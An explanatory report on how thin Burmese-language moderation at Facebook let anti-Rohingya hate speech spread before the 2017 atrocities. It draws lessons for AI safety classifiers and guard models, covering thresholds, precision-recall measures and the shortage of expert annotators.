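# What Facebook's moderation failures in Myanmar imply for AI safety filters in languages with few expert annotators

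## What is a safety classifier, and what was Facebook in Myanmar?

A safety classifier, or filter, is software that labels a text harmful or safe, so that a company can block it, remove it or send it to a person for review. Social networks run classifiers on users' posts, and developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, run them on users' messages and the model's replies. Both uses depend on examples that people have labelled, and in many languages very few people do that work. Burmese, the main language of Myanmar, was one of those languages in the 2010s, when Facebook became the country's main public forum and the army attacked the Rohingya minority.

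### Myanmar and the Rohingya, 2012 to 2017

Myanmar has between 50 and 55 million people, according to BSR (2018), a consultancy Facebook commissioned to assess the platform's effect on human rights there. About 68 percent are Bamar, the group whose language is Burmese, and nearly 88 percent are Buddhist. The Rohingya are a Muslim people of Rakhine State, in the west, and are the majority in its north. Successive military governments tied membership of the nation to a list of 135 "national races" that excludes the Rohingya. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes most Rohingya as de facto stateless and subject to official limits on where they may travel, when they may marry and how many children they may have.

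Violence broke out in Rakhine State in June 2012 and again in October. A government inquiry counted 192 deaths, a figure the UN mission thought much too low. More than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, lost their homes. The government called the violence intercommunal, but the mission found that a Rakhine political party, monks' organisations and some officials had spent months preparing it with a campaign of hate in print, speeches and rallies. Few people in the country had a phone at the time, so the campaign did not depend on Facebook.

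Phone use spread quickly after that. A SIM card cost $150 in 2013 and $1.50 after two foreign operators, Ooredoo and Telenor, entered the market in 2014, according to a *Myanmar Case Study* (2015) by the Alliance for Affordable Internet. Freedom House dates the drop somewhat earlier, with state firms selling a limited number of $1.50 cards by lottery in 2013. Less than 1 percent of the population had a smartphone or home internet in 2009, but by January 2018 Myanmar had about 20 million Facebook users, which BSR notes was also the number of its internet users. For most users, in the UN mission's words, "Facebook is the Internet". Most new phones came with Facebook installed, and shop owners often set up the buyer's account.

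In October 2016 an armed Rohingya group, ARSA, attacked three border police posts, and the army's response drove about 87,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 outposts, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army began what it called "clearance operations" across hundreds of villages. Soldiers shot villagers, raped women and girls on a massive scale and burned houses with people inside. The UN mission counted at least 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed, called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative, and reported that nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018. The International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026).

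The UN mission called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective", but did not determine how far posts had led to violence. A year after the operations began, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), a Reuters investigation, reported more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. One post from December 2013 that called for treating the Rohingya as Hitler treated the Jews was still visible in August 2018. Every stage of Facebook's moderation had to miss that post for it to stay up for more than four years.

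### The moderation chain

The chain has five steps, though for much of this period Facebook did not have all of them.

1. A user reports a post. When Facebook began reviewing content, its system relied entirely on such reports, write King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, two of the company's managers. A report requires someone to see the post, object to it and have some idea of the rules. Facebook did not publish its rules in Burmese until September 2015, according to Wired's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*.
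2. Software scans posts that nobody has reported. A classifier predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system acts on the prediction by deleting the post, showing it to fewer people or sending it to a reviewer. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) sets out this division of labour (Meta is Facebook's parent company).
3. A reviewer, a person who decides whether the post breaks the rules, takes it from a queue. King and Gotimer describe a ranking by how fast the post is spreading, how severe the harm would be and how likely a violation is. Where the software is unsure, the post should go to people with the right language and subject expertise, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.
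4. The reviewer removes the post or leaves it up. Where the software is nearly certain, it may remove the post with no reviewer involved.
5. Someone appeals. Facebook introduced appeals on individual posts only in April 2018, as Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, announced. The first version covered posts that Facebook had taken down. An appeal against a decision to leave a reported post up was still a plan, so in 2017 a user who reported incitement and got a wrong answer had no such appeal.

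In Myanmar, the early chain had little more than the first, third and fourth steps. According to one account in Wired, a single Burmese speaker in Dublin did the reading in early 2014.

Steps two and three also depend on each other. When Meta builds a new classifier, its early predictions about what breaks the rules have low confidence. Reviewers make the final decision, and each decision becomes a training label, a text paired with a verdict. Meta says the classifier becomes accurate after "thousands of human decisions", and King and Gotimer also write that the software needs a large amount of training data from reviewers' work.

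When the same loop has only a handful of reviewers, they make few decisions, so the classifier has few labels to train on and its scores are unreliable. Unreliable scores can't justify automatic removal, and they are little help in choosing posts to review. The reviewers are left with whatever users report, and their next batch of labels covers only those posts. A shortage of reviewers is enough to cause this, even if the language isn't unusually hard. In Myanmar, Zawgyi, a Burmese font encoding that clashed with the international standard, made things worse.

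Matching software offers a partial way around the loop. Once a reviewer has judged one post, the software can find millions of exact or near copies. This should have suited Myanmar, where BSR found that most people passed posts on by copying and pasting the text. But someone who reads Burmese still has to judge the first copy, and the software handles small changes in wording poorly. Meta gives the example of a false health headline that becomes accurate when two words change, which people notice easily and software tends to miss.

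Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces systems that cover the languages of 98 percent of people online. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Meta says people still train and evaluate the models. It reports test results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but doesn't break them down by language, so the 98 percent coverage figure comes with no evidence of how accurate the systems are in Burmese.

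### Guard models, scores and thresholds

A guard model is a safety classifier that checks the user's prompt before it reaches a language model, or the model's response before it reaches the user, and can block what it checks. Many systems check both.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-copied design from Meta in which the classifier is itself a small language model. Its input contains a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The first word of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories violated.

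A language model produces words by assigning a probability to each candidate, so the probability of that first word serves as a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of adapting a guard to a local linguistic context, describes the calculation. The software reports the logarithm of the probability, and exponentiating it gives back the probability, a number between 0 and 1. For example, a log-probability of −0.22 for "unsafe" gives a score of about 0.80.

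The score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard blocks a prompt that scores 0.80 and lets through one that scores 0.40. Setting the threshold means deciding which mistakes are worse, because a low one blocks more harmless text and a high one lets more harmful text through. Facebook's chain in effect has two thresholds, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for sending a post to a reviewer.

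The scores again come from people's labels. Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Llama Guard, and three quarters of the set went into training. Even this set had few examples in some categories, such as suicide and self-harm, which had 89 prompts. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, describes Llama Guard as one of many guard models designed primarily for English.

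### Measuring a classifier

An invented test set contains 100 posts, 10 harmful and 90 safe. A classifier scores each post, and the table shows the results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful posts flagged (of 10) | Safe posts flagged (of 90) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 80% | 1% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 50% | 7% | 0.55 |
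| 0.2 | 9 | 27 | 90% | 25% | 30% | 0.39 |
| 0 (flag everything) | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 6 of 10, so recall is 60 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The classifier flags 12 posts and 6 of them are harmful, so precision is 50 percent. The false positive rate is the share of safe items wrongly flagged, here 6 of 90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high, and it describes performance at a single threshold.

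A low false positive rate can be misleading when harm is rare, as it usually is on a real platform. Suppose the same classifier, at the same threshold, meets 10 harmful posts among 10,000. It still catches 6 of them and flags about 7 percent of the safe posts, but that 7 percent is now about 666 posts. Fewer than one flagged post in a hundred is harmful, and the false alarms would overwhelm a small team of reviewers. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that when one class is much rarer than the other, the common ROC plot, which sets recall against the false positive rate, can make a classifier look better than it is. A plot of precision against recall does not hide this problem.

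AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises that second plot in one number. Each threshold gives one point, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical, and lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 traces the curve. Multiplying each gain in recall in the table by the precision at that point and adding the results gives a rough value of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.5. A proper calculation uses every distinct score as a threshold. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

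A classifier that flags posts at random has an average precision equal to the share of harmful posts in the set, however many it flags. If 10 of 100 posts are harmful, flagging half the posts at random catches on average 5 harmful and 45 safe ones, and flagging a fifth catches 2 and 18. Precision is 10 percent in both cases, so the precision-recall curve is a flat line at 0.10 and the area under it is 0.10. *Ratio law* (2024) derives this formally. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing that uses the same baseline, confirms it by simulation with random scores for 10,000 items. The area is 0.2 when a fifth of the items are positive and 0.8 when four fifths are.

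An AUPRC score therefore means little without knowing what share of the test set is harmful. The invented classifier's 0.5 is five times better than chance on these 100 posts, but it would be no better than chance on a set that was half harmful. Published test sets are often about half harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages including Burmese, balances safe and harmful items in two of its three parts, so guessing would score roughly 50 out of 100 on those parts.

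They chose AUPRC as their main measure because it does not depend on any one threshold, which makes it fair for comparing models. It is less informative about a filter in use, which has to run at some threshold. Suppose the 100 posts were translated into another language, and the classifier ranked them in the same order but gave them all lower scores, so that posts that used to score 0.8 now scored 0.5. AUPRC would not change, but if the operator left the threshold at 0.5, recall would fall from 60 to 40 percent.

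### Low-annotator languages

An annotator is a person who labels the examples used to train or test a classifier. A language is low-annotator if few available people can both read it well and judge what is harmful where it is used.

The more common term is "low-resource language", but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 research papers that use it and found little agreement on what qualifies. The term covers several different shortages, including shortages of text and of annotators, and a language can have one without the other.

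BSR's population figures imply at least 34 million Bamar, and 20 million people in Myanmar were on Facebook by 2018. Neither number is a direct count of Burmese speakers or text, but together they suggest that there is plenty of Burmese text. Developers can collect this text by machine, so a language model may learn to write decent Burmese while its safety classifier has had few Burmese labels to train on.

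Annotators also need more than fluency in the language. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each of the prompt-response pairs that asked for culturally harmful content, and used the majority label. The annotators disagreed more about cultural material than about generic topics. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. Labelling such material reliably requires several people who know the local culture. At four judgements per item, a Burmese dataset the size of Llama Guard's would need about 56,000 judgements.

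## How much did Facebook contribute to the violence against the Rohingya?

The main inquiries all found that Facebook carried a great deal of hatred against the Rohingya, and most of them concluded that it fed public hostility. It is far less clear how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, partly because "Facebook's role" can mean three things. The company left hateful posts up, its ranking software may have shown them to more people, and the army secretly ran pages that published them. A better classifier would have helped much more with some of these problems than with others.

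### The UN mission and the BSR assessment, 2018

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN fact-finding mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. TIME applied the phrase to the violence itself in its headline, *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. In his next sentence, reported in Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018), Darusman made the narrower claim that social media had added substantially to the acrimony, dissension and conflict "within the public", and that hate speech was part of this. That claim is about public feeling and does not address why soldiers burned villages.

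The mission's report, published that summer, used the milder word "significant" for the role of social media and called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). According to ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar*, the report held the army primarily responsible for the crimes and also criticised several other actors, including Facebook and Aung San Suu Kyi, the head of the civilian government.

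The mission's evidence on Facebook consisted largely of public posts. Asia Times counted 289 mentions of the company in the mission's 444-page report, most of them citations for speeches, photographs and statements by soldiers and officials. The mission also documented more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims or the Rohingya, and described them as a small sample. This is good evidence of what powerful people said in public, but it can't show how many people saw a given post or whether anyone who saw it then took part in an attack. The mission asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

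BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) did not establish how much Facebook contributed to the violence. The consultancy's staff visited Myanmar twice between May and September, consulted around 60 people there, and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the assessment, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR wrote that a minority of users were trying to use the platform to incite offline violence, and that Facebook could not solve the problem alone in a country with weak rule of law and deep-rooted prejudice. It also stated that its work was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission on human rights violations, and that judging how well Facebook's policies worked in practice was outside its scope. It recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, which suggests that the company did not already have good figures.

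In response to the assessment, Facebook admitted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to foment division and incite offline violence (Warofka, 2018, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*). Facebook conceded that it had failed to stop other people's misuse, but not that its own software had spread the posts.

### Ranking

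Facebook's software ranks the posts in each user's main feed instead of showing them in chronological order. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argues that this ranking made the company an active participant. Facebook earns money from advertising, so it designs the ranking to keep people on the site longer. Inflammatory posts tend to draw more reactions than dull ones, so the software shows them to more people, some of whom react in turn. On Amnesty's account, a hateful post that nobody removed did further damage because Facebook kept recommending it.

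One of Amnesty's examples comes from Myanmar. Facebook had supported Panzagar ("flower speech"), a local campaign against hate speech, by releasing stickers that users could place under hateful posts in protest. According to an activist who promoted the campaign, Facebook's software counted each sticker as a sign that someone was enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people. This is one person's account, without traffic figures, but it fits the way engagement ranking works, since the software counted responses regardless of the reason for them.

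The rest of Amnesty's case draws heavily on the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. A 2016 document contains the sentence "Our recommendation systems grow the problem", referring to extremism. According to an August 2019 memo, virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement are a significant part of why hate speech flourishes on the platform. According to another, from July 2019, Facebook acted against about 2 percent of hate speech. That is in effect the recall of the whole moderation chain across the platform, two years after the attacks and after the company had spent heavily on repairs.

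Amnesty concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya suffered, directly by amplifying hatred and indirectly by helping the army. This conclusion concerns responsibility under international business standards, which require a company that contributes to a harm to provide the victims with a remedy. It doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people ranking reached or influenced. The memos are strong evidence that Facebook's staff knew of the general mechanism, and the 2016 document shows that some knew before the attacks, but these documents do not measure ranking's effect in Myanmar in 2017. Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, and Meta replied that it could not discuss that period because of litigation.

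### The army's network of pages

The most detailed evidence concerns the army. In 2020, Facebook began giving preserved data to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for courts, according to an update to Warofka's post. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines posts from 43 pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. The posts date from July to December 2017, a period that begins 55 days before the ARSA attacks of 25 August.

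Most of the pages had no visible link to the army. According to CCDCOE's *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*, the campaign reportedly used troll accounts and popular pages about Burmese celebrities, so someone who followed a singer could receive propaganda. The investigators linked the pages to the army through records that ordinary readers can't see. The pages often shared creators, administrators and editors, and regularly posted from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that the army used these addresses too. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes.

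The network published more than 10,000 hateful posts in the six months, or over 50 a day. The posts presented the Rohingya as terrorists, as agents of an Islamic takeover and as a threat to Burmese "racial purity" through their birth rate. One post drew more than 200 comments calling for Rohingya people to be shot, killed or expelled, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM Announces Myanmar Military’s Spread of Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech*, so at least some readers expressed similar hostility.

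The study establishes that the Myanmar army was behind the pages. It can't show what share of the hate speech against the Rohingya came from the army, because the investigators began with pages that Facebook had already found and removed, and monks, politicians and ordinary users also posted against the Rohingya. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) quotes the investigators as saying that the network had the potential to reach millions, but this doesn't show how many people read the posts.

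### The judgment of November 2026

The IIMM's analysis became evidence in The Gambia's case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. According to TRT World, The Gambia also relied on a statement from a senior Meta executive confirming that the company had removed several pages for promoting hatred and violence, including that of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. *Myanmar’s Rohingya People Called ‘Muslim Dogs’ Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Facebook video from August 2017 that The Gambia's lawyers put before the judges, in which a soldier said, "We will clear the villages where those animals live."

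No international criminal tribunal had ruled on the 2017 attacks, whereas one had ruled on the Srebrenica massacre before the ICJ's earlier judgment on Bosnia. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) explains that the lack of a ruling made the UN mission's reports central to the argument over proof. The IIMM's records of administrators and addresses, by contrast, tied the posts to the army without depending on witnesses.

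In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided nine to six on 19 November, the International Court of Justice held a state responsible for genocide for the first time. Eight paragraphs of the judgment cover what it calls the "Facebook military network", and Solomon (2026) summarises them in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* The judges considered 43 Facebook pages and more than 10,000 items of hate speech on 36 of them. (The Star's report on the IIMM study gives 30 pages with hate speech.) They also noted that the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

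The court used the posts as circumstantial evidence of the army's intent. It found that the hate campaign, together with a history of discriminatory laws, had "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". The judges also inferred intent from other factors, including earlier military operations, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children and the systematic nature of the operations. Hate speech takes up three of the 48 paragraphs of the judgment that discuss these factors.

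The Gambia had also argued that the posts themselves amounted to the crime of direct and public incitement to commit genocide. The court rejected this by fourteen votes to one. It accepted that the posts encouraged hatred and violence, but it was not satisfied that their makers had the specific intent to destroy the group or had directly called for genocide. Social networks apply a much broader test. A post that compares an ethnic group to animals can break a rule against hate speech whether or not its author meant to call for genocide, so the ruling doesn't imply that Facebook was right to leave the posts up.

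The six dissenting judges had no doubt that the army had committed serious violations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the army's conduct, so the evidence did not prove an intent to destroy the Rohingya. Myanmar maintains that it was fighting terrorism, and a government spokeswoman called the judgment unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'*, 2026).

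The case does not decide Meta's responsibility, because Meta was not a party and the court has no power to rule on a company's liability. The court's finding about atmosphere concerns the army's posts and the state's laws. The judges did not have to decide whether Facebook should have caught the posts sooner, whether its ranking system spread them, or whether Meta owes the Rohingya anything.

### The case against Meta

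Rohingya refugees have put those questions to other courts. They sued in late 2021 for $150 billion, and Amnesty describes parallel proceedings in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the US case, two women say that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. The obstacle to that case is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A complaint about how Facebook ranks posts has a better chance in principle than one about its failure to remove them, because Facebook does the ranking itself.

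The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Meta on Section 230, and the women asked the full court to rehear the case. In the latest step on record, Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports, Meta opposed the petition and argued that the court didn't need to revisit its reading of the law. The ruling is about immunity, so it doesn't settle whether the algorithms did what the women say they did. If it stands, an American court may never examine the ranking data.

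Meta's position has been fairly consistent. PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022) describes it as the view that Facebook was a neutral platform that malicious people misused and the company moderated badly. Meta has admitted the moderation failure, removed the army's pages and given investigators data about them. It has not conceded that its ranking of content was also at fault, and ranking is where its legal exposure would be greatest if the courts read Section 230 more narrowly.

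### Would the attacks have happened without Facebook?

There are good reasons to think the army would have attacked without Facebook. The violence of 2012 did not depend on Facebook, and the laws that excluded the Rohingya are older still. The attackers in 2017 were mainly soldiers under a chain of command, who did not need Facebook posts to make them follow orders to clear villages. The court's reasoning also gives far more space to the army's actions on the ground than to its posts.

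If Facebook posts moved anyone to violence directly, it was probably civilians like those who joined the soldiers in Rakhine State in 2017. The court held that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain them. In July 2014, a Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist girl. It went viral, deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked the site. Amnesty treats the episode as a warning that the company should have heeded. In October 2026, attackers in Malaysia threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement after two Facebook clips went viral. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that police there believe the clips triggered the attack. In both cases, civilians attacked soon after a particular post, so a causal link is plausible and fairly easy to trace, but neither is much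 evidence of how posts affect an army.

Facebook could also have contributed less directly, through posts that put pressure on people within the perpetrators' own group. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), a scholarly article that draws on observations from Myanmar in the five years before the attacks, argues that the debate has focused too much on content about the Rohingya. It borrows the idea of "in-group policing" from research on genocide. People who organise mass violence also have to define who counts as a loyal member of their own group and what such a person should support. Amnesty describes a post that seems to fit, though it dates from after the attacks. It called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the UN mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and commenters called for the person's death. Posts like this can frighten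 people who might otherwise object, even without mentioning the Rohingya. The article also holds that hate speech warrants action even if no one can show that it caused violence. This is a sensible position for moderators, who have to decide before they know the consequences.

A researcher could measure Facebook's effect by comparing violence in places with similar prejudice and a similar military presence but different levels of Facebook use. Few such comparisons are possible in northern Rakhine, because one army attacked hundreds of villages there within weeks. The alternative is to trace which users saw which posts and what they did next, but finding out who saw what requires Meta's records.

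On present evidence, Facebook probably made it easier for the army to win public support, for some civilians to join in and for others to keep quiet, though it probably did not cause the army to attack. That would still be a serious contribution. It also limits what fixing the moderation chain could have achieved, since even a perfect filter would have left the army, its orders and its other channels in place.

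### What a better classifier could have changed

A classifier would have helped most with posts that stayed up only because nobody at Facebook had read them. Much of this material was crude, and a classifier with enough Burmese training labels should catch a post that compares the Rohingya to dogs or calls for shooting them. Catching such posts early would have mattered because they do their damage while they are spreading.

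Other posts were harder to classify. On 1 September 2017 Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of the army, wrote on his own page that "absolutely, our country has no Rohingya race". The sentence contains no slur or threat, but it is alarming because of who wrote it and what his soldiers were doing that week. A classifier that scores only the text takes neither into account. Since he posted under his own name and rank, the main difficulty was deciding whether to act against him, and Facebook did not ban him until August 2018.

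A classifier can only partly stop ranking from amplifying hateful posts. In November 2018 Warofka announced that Facebook would show graphic violence and dehumanising comments in Myanmar to fewer people while the content awaited review. This reduces the amplification of posts the classifier flags, but the posts it misses still rise if people react to them. A classifier with low recall therefore leaves many hateful posts up with their ranking unchanged. Amnesty's remedy is to change what the ranking rewards, which would reduce the spread of hateful posts even in a language with no working classifier. The Panzagar problem also needed a change of this kind, because an accurate hate speech score would not have stopped the software from counting a protest sticker as approval.

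Facebook removed 37 of the 43 pages in the army's network because they misrepresented who ran them and acted in coordination, and the other six because it considered them to have engaged in human rights violations. It did not cite hate speech as a reason for removing any of them. The investigators identified no hate speech on between 7 and 13 of the pages in those six months, depending on which count is right, so a text classifier would have had nothing to flag on them. Shared administrators, shared addresses and identical posts minutes apart exposed the network, and software can look for all of these without understanding Burmese.

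Still, a working hate speech classifier might have exposed the network sooner. If it had flagged the same text on a celebrity fan page and an apparently unrelated news page within minutes, someone could have asked who ran both. Matching software could then have removed the copies. These pages published about 50 hateful posts a day, so even a very small team of Burmese readers could have read them all.

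## Why did Facebook have so few Burmese reviewers?

Facebook had one reviewer who read Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015. It could easily have paid for more, and people who knew Myanmar had been warning it about hate speech for years, so the shortage was mostly due to Facebook's priorities. When Facebook hired in large numbers in 2018, it ran into problems that money alone could not solve.

### From one reviewer to 99

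Facebook was reluctant to say how many Burmese reviewers it had. In 2018 Mia Garlick, its policy director for the Asia-Pacific region, told Wired only that there were "dozens". The figures for earlier years come from Stecklow, who drew on Facebook employees' messages in a private online group. In 2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking contractor, in Dublin, and a second Burmese speaker joined in early 2015. Later that year, about four people in Dublin and Manila were reviewing posts from 7.3 million users.

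Facebook itself supplied the later figures. Su (2018) reported in *Update on Myanmar* that it had over 60 reviewers in June 2018, and Warofka reported 99 that November. In 2021 Facebook said it had "over 100", according to *Violent hate speech continues to thrive on Facebook in Myanmar*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
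|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 18 million | about 180,000 |
| Late 2021 | over 100 | 28.7 million | under 290,000 |

The user counts come from different sources, so the ratios are rough. Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, used a count of 20 million for late 2018 and got 202,000 users per reviewer. *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, by Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, reports that she compared this with a global average of 115,000. Her average implies about 19,000 reviewers for Facebook's 2.2 billion users. But Facebook told Wired in 2018 that it had just over 7,500, which would put the average nearer 290,000. On that count, Myanmar had roughly its proportional share of reviewers by the middle of 2018, though a proportional share was a low standard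 so soon after the attacks on the Rohingya.

The ratio also leaves out working hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. The whole 2015 team was too small for that. If the 99 reviewers of 2018 spread their shifts evenly, about 24 were on duty at any moment, or one for every 760,000 users.

Former monitors told Stecklow that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, although Facebook said it set no quota. At 1,000 items in an eight-hour day, a reviewer has about 29 seconds for each, and four reviewers would get through 4,000. Facebook did not disclose how many reports came in, so we can't tell whether that was enough, but Su acknowledged that users reported Burmese posts at a low rate. When users report few posts, a small team can keep up with its queue even if the site is full of incitement.

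In July 2014, when the false rape accusation set off riots in Mandalay, the government asked Facebook to remove the posts. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly the company's director of global public policy, describes what followed in her memoir, *Careless People*. According to The Irish Times' *False Facebook reports about alleged rape sparked fatal Myanmar riots* (2025), a case officer in Dublin didn't think the posts broke the rules but couldn't read them, and Google Translate did not cover Burmese. Five hours passed while a senior colleague tried to get the Burmese contractor, who turned out to be at a restaurant, to look at them. Two hours later, Facebook learned that he didn't have his work laptop. Wynn-Williams eventually got staff in California to take the posts down, apparently without anyone at Facebook having read them, and the government unblocked the site four minutes later.

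This account comes from a former executive who now criticizes the company, but its main point, that Facebook had one Burmese reader, matches the employees' messages that Stecklow cites. Meta did not dispute the details in its reply to The Irish Times. It said that the facts had been public since at least 2018 and that it had been too slow to act.

### What happened to a reported post

A Burmese post that a user reported in 2014 might go to Manila, where the consulting and outsourcing firm Accenture reviewed posts from many Asian countries for Facebook under the codename Project Honey Badger. None of the project's reviewers could read Burmese. When a hate speech report came up in a language they didn't understand, "we would say, 'I don't know the language,'" one of them told Stecklow, and Facebook had to deal with the post itself. The only person at Facebook who could read Burmese was the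 contractor in Dublin.

A post that no monitor could read probably stayed up, since former monitors said they were trained to keep content when in doubt. Machine translation would not have solved this. Even in 2018, Facebook's own tool translated a Burmese call to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent) as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Accenture hired its first two Burmese speakers in Manila around 2015. By 2016 it had moved the project to Kuala Lumpur, where it expected to recruit Burmese staff more easily.

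Many posts never reached a reviewer. At first the whole site, including the form for reporting a post, was in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. Volunteers later helped Facebook translate it. Su also blamed the low rate of reports on font problems and users' unfamiliarity with the rules.

Users who managed to report a post could still report the wrong part of it. Activists told Facebook about a post, shared 229 times, that included a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State and called him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photograph didn't break its rules. The activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the user had reported the photograph and not the comment above it. A reviewer fluent in Burmese would have made the same decision if the system had shown only the photograph.

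The UN fact-finding mission had a similar experience with the post described earlier, which called a human rights defender a "national traitor". Investigators reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that it had examined the post and found no violation, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018). Facebook did not answer a message sent to one of its official email addresses. It removed the post several weeks later because someone at the mission had a contact inside the company. Months afterwards, the mission found at least 16 copies still circulating. The calls to kill the man were in the comments, so reviewers who saw only the post may have missed them. People in Myanmar later asked, through BSR, for reviewers to see whole comment threads.

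Facebook then made it harder for users to report hate speech, according to an internal note from May 2019 described in Platformer's *The tier list*. The company would also close some reports without resolving them if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. Reviewers had found no violation in 75 percent of hate speech reports, and the note's author thought reviewers would do more good by looking for serious violations themselves. Relying less on user reports makes less sense in a language where software finds few such violations.

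Reporting hate speech to Facebook in Myanmar still achieves little. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes what happened when researchers reported 100 hateful posts that had each stayed up for at least a month. Facebook accepted 3 of the reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. Most rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, while the accepted reports had no such pattern. The researchers say Facebook may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline, perhaps because it lacks staff or computing time, but they could not rule out an innocent explanation, such as processing reports in batches.

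### The warnings

Civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, according to BSR. Htaike Htaike Aung, an internet policy advocate from Myanmar, met the company in 2013 and explained that reporting posts didn't work there. She told the Associated Press about a photograph of a pile of bamboo sticks, with a caption telling people to be prepared because there was going to be a riot within the Muslim community. Facebook left it up because it broke no rule. The caption alone could be read as a safety warning, and a reviewer would need some knowledge of the riots of that period to see the sticks as weapons.

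In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker on a fellowship at Stanford, took her research on hate speech in Myanmar to Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president. He put her in touch with internet.org, the company's project to bring the internet to developing countries, and with two other officials. She told Stecklow that none of them could deal with the actual problem. She returned in March 2014 with someone from a Myanmar technology group. Callan told Wired that hate speech seemed to be a "low priority" and that Facebook was more excited about how many people in Myanmar were coming online.

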